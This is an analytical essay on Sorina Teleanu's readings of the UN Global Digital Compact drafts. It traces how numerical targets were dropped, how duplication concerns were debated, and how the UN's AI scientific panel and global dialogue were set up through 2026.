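Teleanu's readings of the zero draft and the first revision appeared on the Digital Watch website, each alongside DiploFoundation's copy of the text. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists the main changes between the two drafts, though the list is unsigned and may not be her work. For example, the fifth objective changed from governing AI and other emerging technologies "for humanity" to enhancing their international governance, which commits states to rather less.

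The Internet Society did a similar exercise for a different purpose in its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), which goes through the draft paragraph by paragraph, marks passages as concerning or positive, and proposes new wording. The Society wanted states to promote an "open", "global" and "interoperable" internet, because those words describe a single decentralised network. It thought the draft's words, "universal, free and secure", could mean many things. It also asked negotiators to delete a commitment to "Data Free Flow with Trust", a concept it considered poorly defined.

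The first revision included both changes. Governments were making proposals too, so this doesn't prove that the Internet Society caused the changes. The Society kept pressing, and also published a matrix for each of the three revisions (Internet Society, 2024).

The Society's most sweeping request was to delete all five paragraphs on follow-up, which provided for a new UN office, an implementation map, a web portal, annual reports, and a high-level review every two years. It wanted to rely instead on WSIS, the IGF and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN body that reviews progress on WSIS. The first revision dropped the portal and all but one of the review meetings, but it kept the office, the map and the annual reports.

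### The stocktaking session of 30 May 2024

Two weeks after the first revision, Teleanu discussed it in Geneva with Renata Dwan, special adviser to the UN's technology envoy. DiploAI produced the record of their discussion, Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024), from the recording. Its summary wrongly describes WSIS+20, the 20-year review of WSIS, as the anniversary of an "Open Source Summit", and the transcript sometimes puts part of one speaker's remarks under another's name. Teleanu's meaning is mostly clear, but her exact words are less certain.

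When the moderator asked what was missing from the draft, Teleanu said she wanted governments to explain how they would carry out the compact and check progress. She also thought the text should better reflect the needs of developing countries, and cited the ambassador of Mauritius, who had said that people were talking about AI in places that still had no electricity. The draft covered training for public officials mainly in connection with digital public services, but she thought they needed it in many more areas.

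She also said the draft linked multilingualism to digital skills and needed more nuance. This was slightly unfair, since the first revision also mentioned linguistic diversity in its principles and AI section, though only in general terms.

Much of the session was about duplication. Teleanu asked people to say exactly where the duplication was, and argued that there was not much new in the draft. She listed the review meeting, the AI proposals and new talks on data governance, and mentioned human rights in passing. This somewhat understated the additions. The draft had seven new bodies, funds or processes if one counts the three AI proposals separately and includes the UN office and an advisory service on human rights, although the UN office was to absorb an existing one.

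Her question was still a good one, because a new process duplicates an old one only if both do the same job. Data governance was a fairly clear case. Under the zero draft, the CSTD and the UN Statistical Commission would convene talks on data standards. Under the first revision, the President of the General Assembly would start separate talks in New York. Teleanu said people in Geneva were worried about this because the CSTD already had a role, and she suggested stronger links between the two. In the adopted compact, states assigned the talks to a CSTD working group. She was reporting a concern that many in Geneva shared, so she deserves little personal credit for the change.

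Governments would also have to review the GDC, WSIS and the UN's 2030 Agenda for development within a few years of one another. Teleanu feared this would overload missions with few staff. An Indian participant told the session that his country was confused about where to send people and found it hard to make itself heard at every event. India has a large diplomatic service, so small states were evidently not the only ones struggling.

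The Internet Society wanted to drop most of the new processes, while Teleanu wanted to coordinate them. Her position was more realistic by late May, when governments were already bargaining over the details. But coordination also takes staff, and it reduces the number of meetings less than dropping processes would.

An audience member who called Teleanu the person in Geneva who knew WSIS best asked what she wanted from WSIS+20. She preferred to establish which goals countries had met and then give local communities practical help with the rest. She did not want to renegotiate the original WSIS agreements, a process she expected to be painful. She also suggested putting the documents from all three processes through an AI system to get a single list of goals, though she called this a stupid idea.

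### The book

*Unpacking Global Digital Compact* came out on 8 November 2024, 47 days after the Compact was adopted. The Internet Society's launch announcement, *WEBCAST 8 NOV* (2024), names Teleanu as the author and says she had followed the process for 18 months.

According to the preface, reproduced in Diplo's *Just-in-time publication* (2024), she compared the successive drafts, traced phrases to earlier documents from WSIS, the UN Economic and Social Council and other processes, and used different colours for facts and interpretation. The colours are useful because a writer commenting on a diplomatic text can easily confuse what the words say with what governments probably meant by them.

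Comparing drafts is a good way to find disputes in talks that outsiders cannot fully observe. If a phrase disappears between two drafts, somebody probably objected to it, though the drafts alone don't show who objected or what they gave in return. The book finds that there were fewer concrete targets as the drafts advanced, and that negotiators often fell back on agreed language, wording that states had already accepted in earlier UN texts, when they ran into difficulty.

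The preface also praises the book as comprehensive, balanced and clear. Its writer, who says Teleanu invited the contribution, is very probably Jovan Kurbalija. The online copy carries only Diplo's name, but the text sets out Diplo's plans for updating the book, and Kurbalija runs the organisation. Because the praise comes from a colleague at the institution that published the book, it is better evidence of the book's aims than of its quality. The book does not seem to have received independent reviews.

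### What happened to the targets

Three numerical targets from the zero draft provide a simple test of the first finding.

| Commitment | Zero draft, April 2024 | First revision, May 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of basic broadband | Below 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% | Unchanged | Affordable for as much of the population as possible |
| Minimum internet speed | 10 Mb/s for everyone | Unchanged | Fast and reliable enough for meaningful use |
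| Basic digital skills | 80% of women and men | At least 80% of people | As many people as possible |

The adopted text contains none of the three numbers. All three were still in DiploFoundation's copy of the first revision, so negotiators removed them between mid-May and September. They also weakened the related promise to "agree common targets" for connectivity. In the adopted wording, reproduced in ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents*, states are to "develop and strengthen" targets. The first revision said this would build on the ITU's work, but the final text refers only to "existing work".

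This was a considerable loss. At the Geneva session, Dwan had presented concrete targets as a lesson learned from WSIS and asked how anyone would otherwise know when the goals had been reached. Governments had an obvious reason to prefer softer wording, since a number makes it easy to show who has failed. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, which shares the book's title but is not about the book, also found that the text grew vaguer with each revision as negotiators looked for consensus.

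The second finding is harder to test on these examples, because the new phrases about broadband and skills are vague but do not obviously come from older texts. It is clearer in the case of technology transfer, where the negotiators do seem to have reused wording that everyone had accepted before. The zero draft mentioned technology transfer several times but specified only once that it should be voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms". In the first revision, the co-facilitators dropped "voluntary" and attached "on mutually agreed terms" to every mention. That phrase was already in the 2030 Agenda, and states used it again in the WSIS+20 agreement of December 2025. It lets developing countries keep the subject in the text while assuring richer ones that nobody can force their companies to hand over technology.

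### The AI panel and the dialogue

The zero draft made three proposals on AI. An international scientific panel would assess risks and opportunities and report every six months. An annual global dialogue would bring experts from civil society, universities and companies together with government AI safety institutes. A fund would start with $100 million in voluntary contributions to pay for computing, data and training.

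The first revision extended the panel's scope to other emerging technologies and dropped the requirement to report twice a year. It also turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group" of government experts, in which everyone else had a supporting role.

Teleanu's recorded remarks on these proposals are brief. In Geneva she described the panel as a body that would seek consensus on risks, and then mentioned the contact group. Dwan stepped in to say that the panel was less about risk than about giving every country access to knowledge of where AI was heading, and she described the second proposal as an annual dialogue among all the relevant actors. Teleanu's term "contact group" matched the draft then under negotiation, while Dwan's description was closer to the zero draft. A contact group of officials meeting on the margins of a conference would have given civil society much less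 of a say than an annual dialogue.

States eventually chose the dialogue and limited the panel to AI. They did not set up the fund, and only asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance AI training and resources. The panel and the dialogue fared much better than the numerical targets, probably because governments agree more readily to hold meetings than to commit to results.

The compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to further talks. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* reported serious concerns about whether the two bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The dialogue's co-chairs write summaries, so governments do not have to agree on a text. The dialogue formally launched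 that September, when the Secretary-General was also inviting candidates for the panel, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* (2025).

The panel has 40 members, according to UN News (2026). In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres reminded them that they serve in a personal capacity. Nearly half come from developing regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bengio warned that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely setting the speed and direction of AI development.

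The panel presented its preliminary report at the dialogue's first meeting, a two-day event in Geneva in July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions sent beforehand came from Asia and Africa. Both the panel's report and the discussions described AI capabilities as improving faster than methods for managing the risks.

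Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, welcomed the open consultations but doubted that the dialogue could achieve much by itself. The UN cannot enforce its outcomes, the United States was absent or took little part, and participants said little about AI in war or domestic surveillance. The next session is due in May 2027.

### Overlap since the compact

By then governments had completed WSIS+20. In December 2025 they made the IGF permanent and asked UN agencies for a joint plan to carry out the WSIS and GDC commitments, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Teleanu had called for similar coordination in 2024, though by the end of the talks many others had too. Governments also asked a UN working group to map existing AI training before filling the gaps, and some objected that even this could duplicate other work. CADE, a civil society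 project that Diplo leads, published the account unsigned, so it is not evidence of Teleanu's own view. She does not seem to have published a signed assessment of the AI dialogue's first meeting either.

Diplomats preparing for that meeting still worried about overlap. At a gathering in New York in February 2026, participants strongly cautioned against repeating the work of existing forums, according to the United Nations Foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The organisers of the dialogue later asked contributors which initiatives it should build on and what it could add.

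Teleanu asked where exactly the duplication lies, and for the dialogue the answer is mixed. Its co-chair Egriselda López told UN News that it was the first UN platform for discussing AI governance, so it did not take over another UN body's job. But Aneja and Gupta point out that researchers and civil society groups had already documented many of the harms on its agenda and debated them elsewhere. They want the next session to spend less time establishing those harms and more on what companies and governments must do about them.
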